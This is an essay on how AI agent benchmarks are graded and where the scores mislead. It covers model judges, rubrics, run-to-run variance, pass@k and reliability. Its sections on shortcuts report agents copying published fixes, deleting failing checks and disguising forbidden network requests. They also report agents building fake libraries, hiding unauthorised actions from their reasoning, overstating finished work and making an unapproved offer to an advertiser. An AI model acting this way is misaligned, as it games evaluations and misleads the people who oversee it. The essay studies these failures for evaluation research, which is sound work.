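All four judges did much better than one that marked every banking criterion as met, which would be wrong 33.7% of the time. But Gandalf's 9.2% error rate is further from human accuracy than the bankers' 7.9% disagreement rate suggests. In each disagreement, one of the two bankers matched the final verdict, so disagreements account for an average error rate of only about 4% per banker. Each banker's error rate also includes any criteria on which the senior reviewer overruled them both.

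Accuracy also depends on the type of criterion. Gandalf was wrong on 4.8% of criteria about whether a number matched its source, but 16.1% of those about visual presentation. Criteria that required tracing a value from one file to another were difficult for every judge, with error rates from 14.1% to 28.8%.

A judge's accuracy also depends on what it can examine. Archipelago was nearly as accurate as Gandalf on banking tasks, where most of the result is in documents, but made four times as many errors on personal tasks. A judge may need to see what happened in the messaging or booking service to find out whether an agent sent a message or booked an appointment. The personal tasks aren't public, so nobody else can repeat that comparison.

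Li and colleagues report closer agreement for AgencyBench, whose 138 tasks include building games and websites. Claude Sonnet 4 judges text and code, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judges screenshots and recordings. Four human experts scored a sample of 50 tasks with the same rubrics, and the kappa between the human and model scores was 0.93. This is higher than the 0.82 between the two bankers, but it doesn't show that the models were better judges than people, because the tasks and scoring scales were different and criteria for a simple game may be easier to apply than criteria for a merger model. A fair comparison would need to measure how closely human experts agree with each other on the same work.

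The Center for AI Safety cites OpenAI's finding that its automated grader for GDPval agreed with human experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. OpenAI doesn't consider the grader a full substitute for the experts.

### When a judge is wrong in one direction

Random grading errors partly cancel out over many tasks, but errors in one direction don't. The Center for AI Safety built a model judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted its threshold until it accepted roughly 3% of four earlier agents' work, about the same share as people had. The judge then accepted far too many projects from newer models. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 8.33%.

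This is probably because the newer models' work looked more professional, while its remaining faults were visible only to someone who could operate design or video software. Such a judge could make progress look faster than it is. The judge still ranked the models almost as people did (rank correlation 0.90), so it's more useful for comparing models than for measuring how much of their work a client would accept.

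Different instructions can also change a judge's scores. When Dücker and colleagues gave Gandalf guidance on banking conventions, it marked criteria as unmet 2.2 percentage points more often. It caught more real faults but also raised more false alarms, so its overall accuracy didn't measurably change. Two equally accurate judges could therefore give the same agent different scores.

Model judges are also known to be swayed by irrelevant features. When comparing two answers, a judge may prefer the one it reads first, the longer one, or one written by a related model. Swapping the order of the answers and using a judge from another company can help. AgencyBench's text judge is a Claude model that grades other Claude models, and its high average agreement with people doesn't rule out a small preference for Claude's answers.

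### Whether a rubric only moves the ambiguity

The main argument for rubrics is that they can cover qualities no script can check, accept work in many forms, and show where it fell short. A developer learns much less from a maintainer who rejects a patch without explanation.

A sceptic could object that a rubric only moves the ambiguity from the request into the criteria. If people can't agree on what makes a report good, a criterion such as "the analysis is insightful" won't help them agree, and the weights assigned to the criteria are just somebody's opinion.

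Narrower criteria can make a rubric less ambiguous. The bankers' rubrics had a median of 104 criteria per task, many as specific as whether a figure fell within 5% of a stated value, which helps explain why the bankers agreed so often. Overall verdicts can be just as ambiguous as rubric criteria, but the ambiguity is harder to see because the reviewer's standards are unstated. For example, METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged.

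Test authors can also find bad criteria before they grade any agents. For *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (2026), experts reviewed the proposed criteria for 43 coding tasks, checking whether each task's requirements supported its criteria and whether the list omitted anything important. They revised or removed 56 criteria, leaving 750.

These replies answer the complaint about vague criteria better than the complaint about the choice of criteria. The bankers agreed on whether the work met each criterion, but they weren't asked whether the list described a good financial model. A presentation could have all the right figures and labels and still fail to persuade a client. To find out how often this happens, a test author could check a rubric the way METR checked SWE-bench's tests, by asking professionals who haven't seen the criteria whether they would accept the work.

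## What a pass can hide: shortcuts and harmful steps

When a banker marks a finished spreadsheet, or a script inspects a booking database or runs tests on a repaired program, the grade depends only on the outcome. A pass can therefore hide two problems. The agent may have reached the required state without doing the work, for instance by copying a repair that the project's maintainers had already published. Or it may have done the work but caused harm along the way. For example, an airline agent that reads a stranger's reservation while searching for its customer's has exposed private data, but it still passes because reading leaves the database unchanged.

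### Shortcuts and how to define them

Hamin and Edelman, of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US standards agency NIST, reported on such shortcuts in late 2025. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what evaluators want a task to measure and what they built, in a way that undermines the measurement. In *solution contamination*, the agent finds information that reveals the solution. An agent asked to repair the importer could, for example, copy the published fix. In *grader gaming*, the agent satisfies the automated check without fulfilling the request. Here it could write code that works only for the file in the hidden test.

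CAISI's *Background* explains that an agent can cheat in this sense without breaking a rule or knowing that it has done anything wrong. A programmer might well look for an existing fix before writing one. But the test should predict how an agent will handle bugs that nobody has fixed yet, and a copied fix is no evidence of that. Copying also puts models that keep to the spirit of the task at a disadvantage.

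CAISI searched its old transcripts for shortcuts that had led to a pass. On SWE-bench Verified, it found that agents looked up newer code in 0.1% of trials and gamed the tests in 0.2%. In one case, o4-mini removed the failing check instead of fixing the cause. The rate of shortcuts was 4.8% on an internal version of CVE-Bench, a security test that requires agents to exploit a particular software flaw. Agents sometimes disabled the server by cruder means instead.

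These are lower bounds, and failed attempts were much more common. CAISI reports that all 14 models in one comparison tried to guess the secret answer to at least one security puzzle, and none succeeded. The models are also old now. CAISI cites an experiment by a team from Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon, who made the tasks in well-known benchmarks impossible to solve and counted how often models cheated. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often.

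### How often agents copy published fixes

Code repair tests are especially open to shortcuts, because every task built from a resolved issue already has a published solution. While revising SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of these tasks, about two thirds, and perhaps partly from memory. The other 114 had added nearly 16 percentage points to its score on the 731-task benchmark, although it may have failed a few of them the second time by chance.

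SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repair of the same benchmark, blocks code-hosting sites, hides files related to the tests and refines 102 tasks. Dan and colleagues report that 186 of one model's passes became failures once the leaks were closed, while 15 failures became passes. Chance alone would have changed about as many results in each direction, so it probably explains few of the 186. The net loss is 171 tasks, or 23 percentage points if the comparison covered all 731.

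Cursor, which sells a coding tool, had an agent audit transcripts from SWE-Bench Pro. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful repairs used a fix the model had retrieved. The model's score dropped sharply when Cursor restricted internet access and sealed the projects' version histories. The model might have solved some of those tasks without the retrieved fix, since agents also copy solutions they could have worked out.

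Models differ greatly in how often they copy. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix in 312 of 439 repair trials, and Claude models in 4 of 445. The researchers had relied on the prompt to keep agents offline, and later enforced the rule at the network level. DeepSeek and Qwen agents passed 96% of the trials in which they fetched the fix and 71% of those in which they never used the network. The two sets of trials may have involved different tasks, so copying may not explain the whole gap. Copying rates can also vary between tests of the same company's models, as Claude models almost never copied here but often did in Cursor's audit.

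An agent may be able to find the fix for a coding task without using the internet. SWE-Bench Pro's public containers included later versions of each project, which contained the fix. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) compares models' scores in these containers and in cleaned copies. Removing the later versions lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 57.5% to 50.6% and GPT-5.4's by 3.3 points, but hardly affected several other models. GPT-5.4 had opened the fix in 5.3% of tasks, more than the 3.3 points it lost, so it could probably have solved some of those tasks anyway. A leak that helps only some models can change their ranking as well as their scores.

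### Correct results reached by bad steps

A pass that conceals a broken rule is a *corrupt success*, in the terminology of Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*. They ran GPT-5, Kimi K2 Thinking and Mistral Large 3 four times on each of τ-bench's airline and retail tasks. GPT-5 then read the transcripts and checked for six faults:

- breaking the company's policy
- misstating the policy
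- reporting data that no tool had returned
- claiming an action that the agent hadn't taken
- ignoring the customer's wishes
- leaving a question unanswered without explanation

Between 27% and 78% of the passes had at least one of these faults. Under the official grading, the models passed 18% to 58% of tasks in all four trials. When Cao and colleagues counted corrupt successes as failures, the range fell to between 2% and 24%.

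These figures probably overstate the harm. An unanswered question counts as much as an improper refund, and GPT-5 judged its own work as well as that of the other two models. An audit by Kirgis and colleagues also found that some of the airline tasks force the agent to break a rule, because their reference answers conflict with the policy. Cao and colleagues found contradictions in the grading too.

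*Willful Disobedience* (2026) examines trials with perfect scores on τ²-bench, and many of the violations it describes are minor. In 449 instances, an agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which the instructions forbade. In 11, an agent did a sum itself instead of using the calculator. The paper quotes one of these sums, 248 + 259 = 507, which is correct. A customer would hardly care about either kind of violation. A count of broken rules is therefore a poor measure of danger unless someone also judges how serious each violation is.

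### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, tested nine models on nine benchmarks, including τ-bench's airline tasks and a small selection from SWE-bench Verified. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000 in total.

They also compared the same models at different levels of reasoning effort. In 21 of 36 comparisons, more effort gave equal or lower accuracy. In their abstract, they describe this as lower accuracy in most runs, a slight overstatement because the 21 include ties. They could afford only one run of most configurations, so chance explains some of the differences, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Still, a developer can't assume that paying for more reasoning will improve an agent's results.

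A language model then searched transcripts from four of the benchmarks for specific behaviours. On AssistantBench, a test of web research, agents came across the benchmark's answers eight times, on the data-sharing site Hugging Face or in research papers. In at least two of those cases, the agent carried on with the task without using the answer. On two scientific benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible values into their code instead of calculating them.

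The airline transcripts contained expensive mistakes. One agent paid with the wrong credit card and couldn't reverse the charge. Another spent $2,010 for a customer with a budget of $1,000, and a third refunded $200 when the customer was due $100. Most such mistakes change the database, so the grader would normally fail them, which weakens these examples as evidence of hidden harm. But the grade doesn't show how bad a failure was, because every failure scores 0.

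All these airline examples came from a scaffold that Kapoor and colleagues later excluded from their results. The scaffold, part of the benchmark's official code, showed agents sample conversations taken from the test. The researchers had spent about $1,000 on it before they found the problem in the transcripts, and the scores alone would not have shown it.

### What the defences leave uncaught

The simplest defence against copying is to cut off the internet. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations fully offline, and in security tests it allows only package installation and approved sites, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, the agent's container can reach only the service that runs the model. With the network open, Claude Opus 5 had contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs. The restriction stopped this contact and also blocked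 an agent's attempt to disguise a forbidden request as permitted traffic.

Blocking the network doesn't remove answers that a model memorised in training or that someone left in the container. It also cuts off access to documentation and software packages that a programmer would normally use, so the score may understate what the agent could do at work. It isn't an option for tests of web research such as AssistantBench.

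Closing the network also led some agents to a different shortcut. When they couldn't download a library, they made a fake one outside the patch they would submit, so their repairs passed in their own containers. Dan and colleagues caught this by applying each patch to a fresh copy of the original container, which lacked the fake library, and running the tests there.

Re-grading in a fresh copy removes only what is outside the patch. A patch that contains a fake library can still pass, so Dan and colleagues search for fake libraries separately. A copied fix also still passes, as does code that satisfies weak tests without meeting the request. The method is also hard to apply to Terminal-Bench, which grades the state of the whole machine, because starting from a fresh machine would erase the agent's work.

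Reading transcripts can catch shortcuts that get past both defences. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes giving three model judges the transcript, the official grade, the intended solution and a list of known shortcuts. Each judge rates its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reports cases that average at least 5. People then check the successful cases. In early versions, CAISI deliberately made the judges too suspicious, because a person can dismiss a false alarm but will never see a case the judges missed.

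Missed cases are the main weakness of this method. People who checked samples of the behaviour flagged for the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* confirmed between 87% and 100% of it, depending on the benchmark. But Kapoor and colleagues didn't measure how much the judge had overlooked, which would have meant reading many long transcripts in which it had flagged nothing.

An agent's reasoning may not help a reviewer either. The technology news site The Decoder reports that in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of its unauthorised actions in 40% of cases. The tool calls still record what the agent did, but the reviewer has to recognise the problem from those alone. If a model recalls a fix from training, the transcript may show no trace of it.

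The rules also have to be clear to be enforceable. CAISI had told agents on CVE-Bench not to look up any additional information, although it considered downloading the target's source code legitimate. It now explicitly permits downloading the code and forbids looking up analyses of the flaw. The clearer rules reduced false alarms from its judges.

### Are outcomes all that matter?

Kirgis and colleagues argue that no evaluation of an agent is credible unless someone analyses its transcripts. They answer three objections.

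One objection to reading transcripts is that better tests would make it unnecessary. If a benchmark has no leaks and its grader works, a pass means what it should. Supporters of reading transcripts reply that nobody can foresee every shortcut, especially as tasks get longer and agents more capable. The fake libraries are a good example, since they appeared only after the test's designers had closed another loophole. However, the lasting fix was a better grading procedure, which works even if nobody reads the transcripts. Reading them is most useful for finding problems that a change to the test can then fix.

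Another objection is that "a win is a win". A company whose importer keeps crashing doesn't care whether the agent wrote the repair or found it, and separate tests can check for harmful actions. Kirgis and colleagues reply that this confuses evaluation with deployment. A benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will perform on future work, so it matters whether the agent would still succeed if its surroundings changed slightly. Many of the successes that relied on copied fixes disappeared when agents lost access to GitHub. The objection is stronger when the agent will have the same resources at work, because knowing where to find a fix is a useful skill there. It is weaker when the agent causes harm, since a separate safety test covers only the harms its author thought of.

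The last, practical objection is that long transcripts need model judges, which make mistakes and must themselves be evaluated. Reading is also expensive, and the money might be better spent on more tasks or more trials. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behaviour is much easier than carrying out a long task, so a model that is a poor agent can still be a competent reader. They also say that reading a few transcripts closely is more useful than running more trials, but they don't test this. Their airline audit partly supports them. More trials would not have corrected the 25 faulty tasks, but the researchers still had to check each task by hand after the model judges had read the transcripts.

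How carefully someone has to read depends on what they want to know. A few confirmed cases are enough to show that an agent sometimes deletes a customer's data, and the main risk is missing one. To estimate how much shortcuts have inflated a score, the reader also needs to know how many flags are false and how many of the real shortcuts ended in a pass, since shortcuts in failed trials don't raise the score.

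## Repeated runs, reliability and statistical error

An agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, even when the request, environment and grader are the same. In *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, GLM-5.1 attempted 32 combinations of scenario and simulated user five times each. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. The standard deviation of its overall score was less than one point out of 100, so that score gave no sign that the agent was unreliable on half of the test.

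### Why results change from run to run

A language model writes by choosing one token after another, normally with some randomness. Developers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called *temperature*. At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the token it rates most likely, so it should produce the same output every time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, list several reasons why it doesn't. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can depend on how busy the server is. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that tiny difference can change which one the model chooses.

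Small differences grow over an agent's run because each step depends on the earlier ones. A different search term may lead the agent to a different file and then to a different repair. In τ-bench, the simulated customer adds more variation. Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature to 0 but the customer's to 1, so the wording of the same request varies from trial to trial.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary between runs, using 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two scaffolds. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero. If two equally good agents each go through the benchmark once, and each agent's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, their scores will differ by 2 points or more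 about a third of the time. Averaging five runs of each agent reduces this to about 4% of the time. Many papers report improvements of 2 or 3 points from single runs, which is weak evidence that anything improved. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that the spread depends on the tasks and models, so developers should measure it on their own tests.

### pass@k and pass^k

Two measures describe what happens over several trials. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* trials succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all *k* succeed. If an agent attempts a task *n* times and succeeds *c* times, Yao and colleagues give these unbiased estimates for the task:

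pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. C(n, k) counts all the groups of *k* trials among the *n*, C(c, k) counts those with only successes, and C(n − c, k) counts those with only failures. The benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

For an agent with 6 successes in 8 trials, the estimates are as follows.

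| k | pass^k | pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| 2 | 15/28 = 0.54 | 27/28 = 0.96 |
| 4 | 15/70 = 0.21 | 70/70 = 1.00 |

Raising an observed success rate to the fourth power overestimates pass^4 on average. For an agent that succeeded in 6 out of 8 runs, this gives 0.75⁴, or 0.32, instead of 0.21. The calculation would be right if the agent's true success rate were exactly 75%, as in Anthropic's example of an agent with a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. But 6 out of 8 is only an estimate, and when it is raised to a power, an overestimate raises the result more than an equally large underestimate lowers it.

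pass^k can't be calculated from an agent's average score on a benchmark. Two agents with the same average can have very different pass^k scores.

| Agent | Average | pass^4 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same half of the tasks | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Solves every task half the time | 50% | 6.25% | 93.75% |

An employer could give the first agent the tasks it can do and keep the rest for people, but somebody would have to check every result from the second.

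Real agents fall between these extremes. In 2024, GPT-4o averaged 61.2% on τ-bench's retail tasks, and its pass^8 was just under 25%. Its pass^8 would have been 61% if it had always solved the same tasks, and about 2% if it had been equally likely to solve every task. So GPT-4o solved some tasks almost every time and a larger number only sometimes.

A booking agent needs a high pass^k because it gets one chance with each customer, and a wrong cancellation may be hard to undo. The average score estimates the share of requests the agent handles correctly, but pass^k also shows whether customers with the same request can expect the same treatment. Rabanser and colleagues cite New York City's chatbot for businesses, which gave different wrong answers to ten journalists who asked it the same question.

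For a coding tool that can write several repairs and test each one, pass@k is more suitable, because the tool needs only one good repair, though it also has to identify it. The tool has no access to a benchmark's hidden tests, and its own tests may accept a wrong repair, so pass@k is an upper limit on how often it can deliver a good one. If a tool submits its first attempt unchecked, the plain success rate is the right measure.

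The value of *k*, the number of attempts, should match the intended use. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of succeeding on all of 100 independent attempts (pass^100), while one that succeeds 5% of the time has a chance of over 99% of succeeding at least once (pass@100).

### How much a score on 50 tasks can show

Even a perfectly repeatable agent would get a different score on a different set of tasks. Suppose that an agent passes 30 of 50 tasks, with one trial each. The *Wilson interval* gives the range of true success rates that fit this result reasonably well:

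(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If an agent passes 30 of 50 tasks (p = 0.6, n = 50), the 95% confidence interval (z = 1.96) runs from about 46% to 72%. This interval estimates the "true rate", which is the agent's success rate over all the tasks of this kind that someone might have written. With 300 passes in 500 tasks, the interval narrows to between 56% and 64%.

Repeating trials removes only part of this uncertainty. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) treats a test as two draws, first of tasks from a large population and then of attempts at each task. If there are *T* tasks with *K* trials each, the variance of the average score is:

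B/T + W/(TK)

*B* is how much the agent's success rate varies between tasks, and *W* is how much its results vary between trials of the same task. Running more trials per task reduces only the second term, while adding more tasks reduces both.

Of the two agents with a 50% average, one solves each task half the time. Testing it on 50 tasks with one trial each gives a standard error of 7.1 percentage points, and running four trials each cuts this to 3.5. The other agent always solves the same half of the tasks, so repeating them gives the same results and the standard error stays at 7.1 points.

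Test designers should find out whether results vary more between trials or between tasks. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a 213-scenario test of voice agents, results varied more between trials than between scenarios on all nine measures, so repeating trials was worthwhile. *PhysDesignBench* (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 5.5 three times on 26 engineering tasks and reports a 95% interval of 0.305 to 0.326 for its average score. This narrow interval applies only to repeated runs of the same 26 tasks, and a different 26 could give a very different score.

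A tester who runs 50 tasks four times each shouldn't treat the results as if they came from 200 separate tasks. For 120 passes in 200 runs, the Wilson formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 53% to 67%, which is much too narrow if the agent usually gets the same result each time it repeats a task. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends *clustered* standard errors, which treat related results as a group. According to *evalci* (2026), clustered errors can be more than three times as large as the simple standard errors that most reports use.

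It helps to compare two agents on the same tasks and look at where their results differ. Suppose one passes 30 of 50 tasks and the other passes 35. If the second passes every task the first does plus five more, all five differences favour it, and two equally good agents would produce such a one-sided split only about 6% of the time. If the second instead passes 15 tasks that the first fails and fails 10 that the first passes, equally good agents would produce a split at least that uneven about 42% of the time. The scores are the same in both cases, but only the first gives much reason to think one agent is better.

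A small test can be useful early in development. Anthropic suggests that developers begin with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures, because early changes to an agent often have large effects. As the agent improves and the effects get smaller, developers need more tasks to detect them. If an agent succeeds 60% of the time, a 95% confidence interval of 5 points on either side requires about 370 tasks.

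### Whether reliability has kept pace with accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues borrowed ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous, and divided reliability into four dimensions with twelve measures.

| Dimension | What it covers | How they measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Results, types of action, order of actions, and resources used | Compare five runs of the same task |
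| Robustness | Tool faults, changed data formats and reworded requests | Divide accuracy under the change by normal accuracy, up to a limit of 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score | Compare the agent's stated confidence with its results |
| Safety | Broken rules and the severity of the harm | Have GPT-4o review the transcripts |

*Calibration* means that an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, so it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it states 80% confidence. *Discrimination* means that it is more confident about its successes than its failures. The *Brier score* combines the two. It is the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The researchers subtract it from 1 so that higher is better.

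The consistency score is the average of (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where *p* is the share of the five runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. The February 2026 preprint used a faulty formula that gave 0 to every task with mixed results, so its consistency figures are too low.

The final version of the study covers 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. They attempted 165 questions from GAIA, a test of web research and other general tasks, and 26 τ-bench airline tasks with no known faults. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's updated leaderboard, calculates overall reliability as the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It scores safety separately so that good results elsewhere can't hide a rare disaster. The most reliable agent scores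 0.87 and has an accuracy of 74.6%. The most accurate agent, at 80.0%, ranks third for reliability with 0.85.

The next table compares three models on the airline tasks, using Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | March 2024 | December 2025 | April 2026 |
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
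| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Consistency | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Predictability | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Safety | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability. On the airline tasks, the small improvement is partly an effect of the scale, because Claude 3 Haiku's reliability was already 0.70 out of 1 and couldn't have risen nearly fourfold, as accuracy did. From Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, accuracy rose by 74% of the distance to a perfect score and reliability by 63%, which isn't a large difference.

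The evidence that reliability improved less than accuracy is much stronger for GAIA. In Princeton HAL's results, accuracy rose from 12.9% to 62.8% between the same two models, which is 57% of the distance to a perfect score. Reliability rose from 0.69 to 0.79, or 32% of the distance, and consistency fell from 0.71 to 0.61. Part of Claude 3 Haiku's consistency came from failing the same questions every time. Rabanser and colleagues also suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a problem, so their runs vary more. Agents generally chose similar types of action in each run but took them in a different order.

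Higher accuracy also explains part of the rise in predictability. An agent that claimed 90% confidence on every task would score 0.35 if it solved 20% of them and 0.83 if it solved 80%, even though its confidence would still not distinguish successes from failures. Those figures are close to the scores of Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5. Discrimination, the chance that an agent is more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure, is better evidence of progress. On the airline tasks it rose from 41% to 72%, where 50% is no better than guessing. On GAIA, it didn't improve noticeably in newer models.

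Most models had nearly perfect scores for handling tool faults, which seems to contradict the low recovery rates in ToolMaze, but these faults were much milder. The researchers made 20% of calls go wrong, but their published pseudocode retries a faulty call up to three times before it returns an error. By the probabilities they give, only about 2% of calls would still fail after the retries. Rewording the request caused more trouble, especially on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of a question can lead an agent to run a different search.

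Safety improved most. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule on 64% of the airline tasks, while GPT-5.5 did so on 6%. The remaining violations were only slightly less severe, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common kind.

With 26 airline tasks, small differences between the leading agents are weak evidence that one is better than another. The Wilson interval for GPT-5.5's accuracy runs from about 61% to 91%, and running each task five times narrows it only slightly because the runs usually give the same result. The study also used one scaffold for each benchmark, and a temperature of zero where the models supported it, which may make agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use.

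Rabanser and colleagues note that no current agent is close to perfect on realistic tasks, so reliability needs a separate measure. They accept that a perfect agent would not need one, since an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. They also accept that reliability matters less when a person reviews the work. An agent that fails unpredictably 10% of the time may be a useful coding assistant but a poor choice for issuing refunds unsupervised.

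### Searching for an agent's weakest conditions

A developer may want to know which types of task an agent handles worst, as well as how it does on average. The lowest score in a long list of task types is usually low partly through bad luck. If a tester compares two equally good agents on 20 types of task, and each comparison has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Similarly, the agent with the best average has probably been lucky, so a tester who relies on that average is likely to overestimate the agent.

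*Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a correction for developers who do both with the same data. The paper applies it to *workflows*, different ways of organising an agent's work, such as making it plan first or ask before it acts. The method has five steps.

1. Divide the tasks into a discovery set and a confirmation set, keeping all the trials of a task together.
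2. On the discovery set, choose the best workflow and look for the kind of task on which its advantage shrinks most. Define that kind by features known before the run, such as the tools a task requires, and give tasks with those features more weight.
3. Check that the weighting doesn't depend on just a few tasks, and that a slightly different discovery set would have led to a similar one.
4. Freeze the weighting, apply it to the confirmation set and compare the same workflows again.
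5. Report a result for every claim planned in advance, with error margins that allow for the number of claims. If the weighting was unstable, make no claim.

Xu and colleagues tried this on 80 τ-bench tasks with three workflows and two trials of each, or 480 runs per model. With Qwen3-8B, a workflow that planned ahead and checked its work beat the simple ReAct loop by 3.75 points on the 40 discovery tasks, or three successes in 80 trials. The lead disappeared on the 40 confirmation tasks. With Qwen2.5-7B, a different workflow did best on the discovery tasks, and its lead of 2.5 points on the confirmation tasks was too small to confirm. None of the weightings was stable enough to use, so the method confirmed none of the ten planned claims for either model.

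Forty tasks are too few to detect a difference of a few points, and the small models failed many of the tasks under every workflow, so these results don't show that the workflows were equally good. Xu and colleagues' simulations suggest that reusing the same data can be a fairly mild problem. In one, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so 91.6% of the time with reused data and 93.6% with separate sets.

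The method's main drawback is that it needs many tasks. In a simulation with 200 tasks and a weakness planted among them, it found and confirmed the weakness 64.6% of the time, and it falsely reported one less than 2% of the time when there was none. τ-bench has only 165 airline and retail tasks, and Xu and colleagues warn that repeating the same tasks is no substitute for adding new ones.

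## How far the scores carry over to real work

Repeating a test makes its score more precise, but the test may still be unlike the job. Most tests give an agent one request and all the files it needs, and the tester can reset everything afterwards. In real work, an employee has to learn what a job requires from colleagues and old documents, some of them wrong. Commercial websites try to keep automated visitors out, and resetting the software doesn't undo a mistaken offer that a customer has already received. Several studies from 2026 test agents under one or more of these conditions.

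### A software company with 26 colleagues

*SWE-CoWork* (Lei and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents as employees of a simulated software company. Its 101 assignments use 101 real repositories, and each begins with a short handover note. The agent has to learn the remaining requirements from 26 simulated colleagues and the company's records, then write the code, test it and report what it has finished. Antipov (2026) reports in *На экзаменах гении, в офисе беспомощны* that some records describe decisions the company has since rejected, and that colleagues may know only part of the answer or ask the agent to wait.

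The assignments are much larger than a typical bug fix. Cornelißen (2026), in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*, reports that the average reference solution adds nearly 3,000 lines of code across 60 files. The agent has eight hours. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.9% of the fail-to-pass tests and completed 8 of the 101 assignments, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 63.8% and completed 7. None of the other nine models completed more than one.

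Both figures can be true of the same runs because the 63% is the share of tests that passed, while an assignment is complete only if all its tests pass. Claude Opus 5.5 reported finishing about eight requirements per assignment. If an agent had a 63% chance of meeting each of eight requirements, independently of the others, it would meet all eight only 0.63⁸, or 2.5%, of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, and one requirement may have several tests. Still, requiring every test to pass could explain the whole gap. Some of the gap may also come from damage to existing features, since Antipov notes that a complete assignment must leave everything that already worked intact.

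Whether the rule is too strict depends on who receives the work. A programmer who can finish the job may find an agent that does most of it useful, but only if the agent says which parts are missing. Claude Opus 5.5 reported 826 requirements as done, but 255 of them failed their tests.

Lei and colleagues also gave two models all the requirements at the start. GPT-6 Astra then passed about 79% of the fail-to-pass tests but still completed only 8 of 101 assignments. By the same simple calculation, its completion rate should have risen to about 15%, so missing information was evidently not the only obstacle in most assignments. However, with so few successes, the true completion rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 15%, and the experiment could have missed a modest improvement.

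Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. In 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait, it never followed up. Even when it had a requirement, it often failed to implement it, and these omissions accounted for 56% of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a requirement.

A language model played the colleagues, and real ones might answer differently or follow up with an agent that had stopped messaging them. Lei et al. also report no scores for human engineers, so it's unclear how many of these assignments a person would finish in eight hours.

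Faisal (2026), in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*, reports the same pattern on Stripe Evals, a test of payment software. Agents averaged 78.1%, but only 29.4% of runs passed every required check.

### Decisions that belong to someone else

The programming in SWE-CoWork is hard even without the coworkers. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala et al., 2026) keeps the technical work easy so that the difficulty will come from dealing with other people. In each of 100 tasks, the agent spends a simulated workday in one of 60 occupations, among coworkers with their own authority and goals.

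In one task, the agent acts as a television programming director when a network broadcast displaces a local show. The agent has to update the listings and tell the people affected. GPT-6.2 Astra did this, but in two of three runs it also offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had approved one. In one of those runs it tried to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser had already received it.

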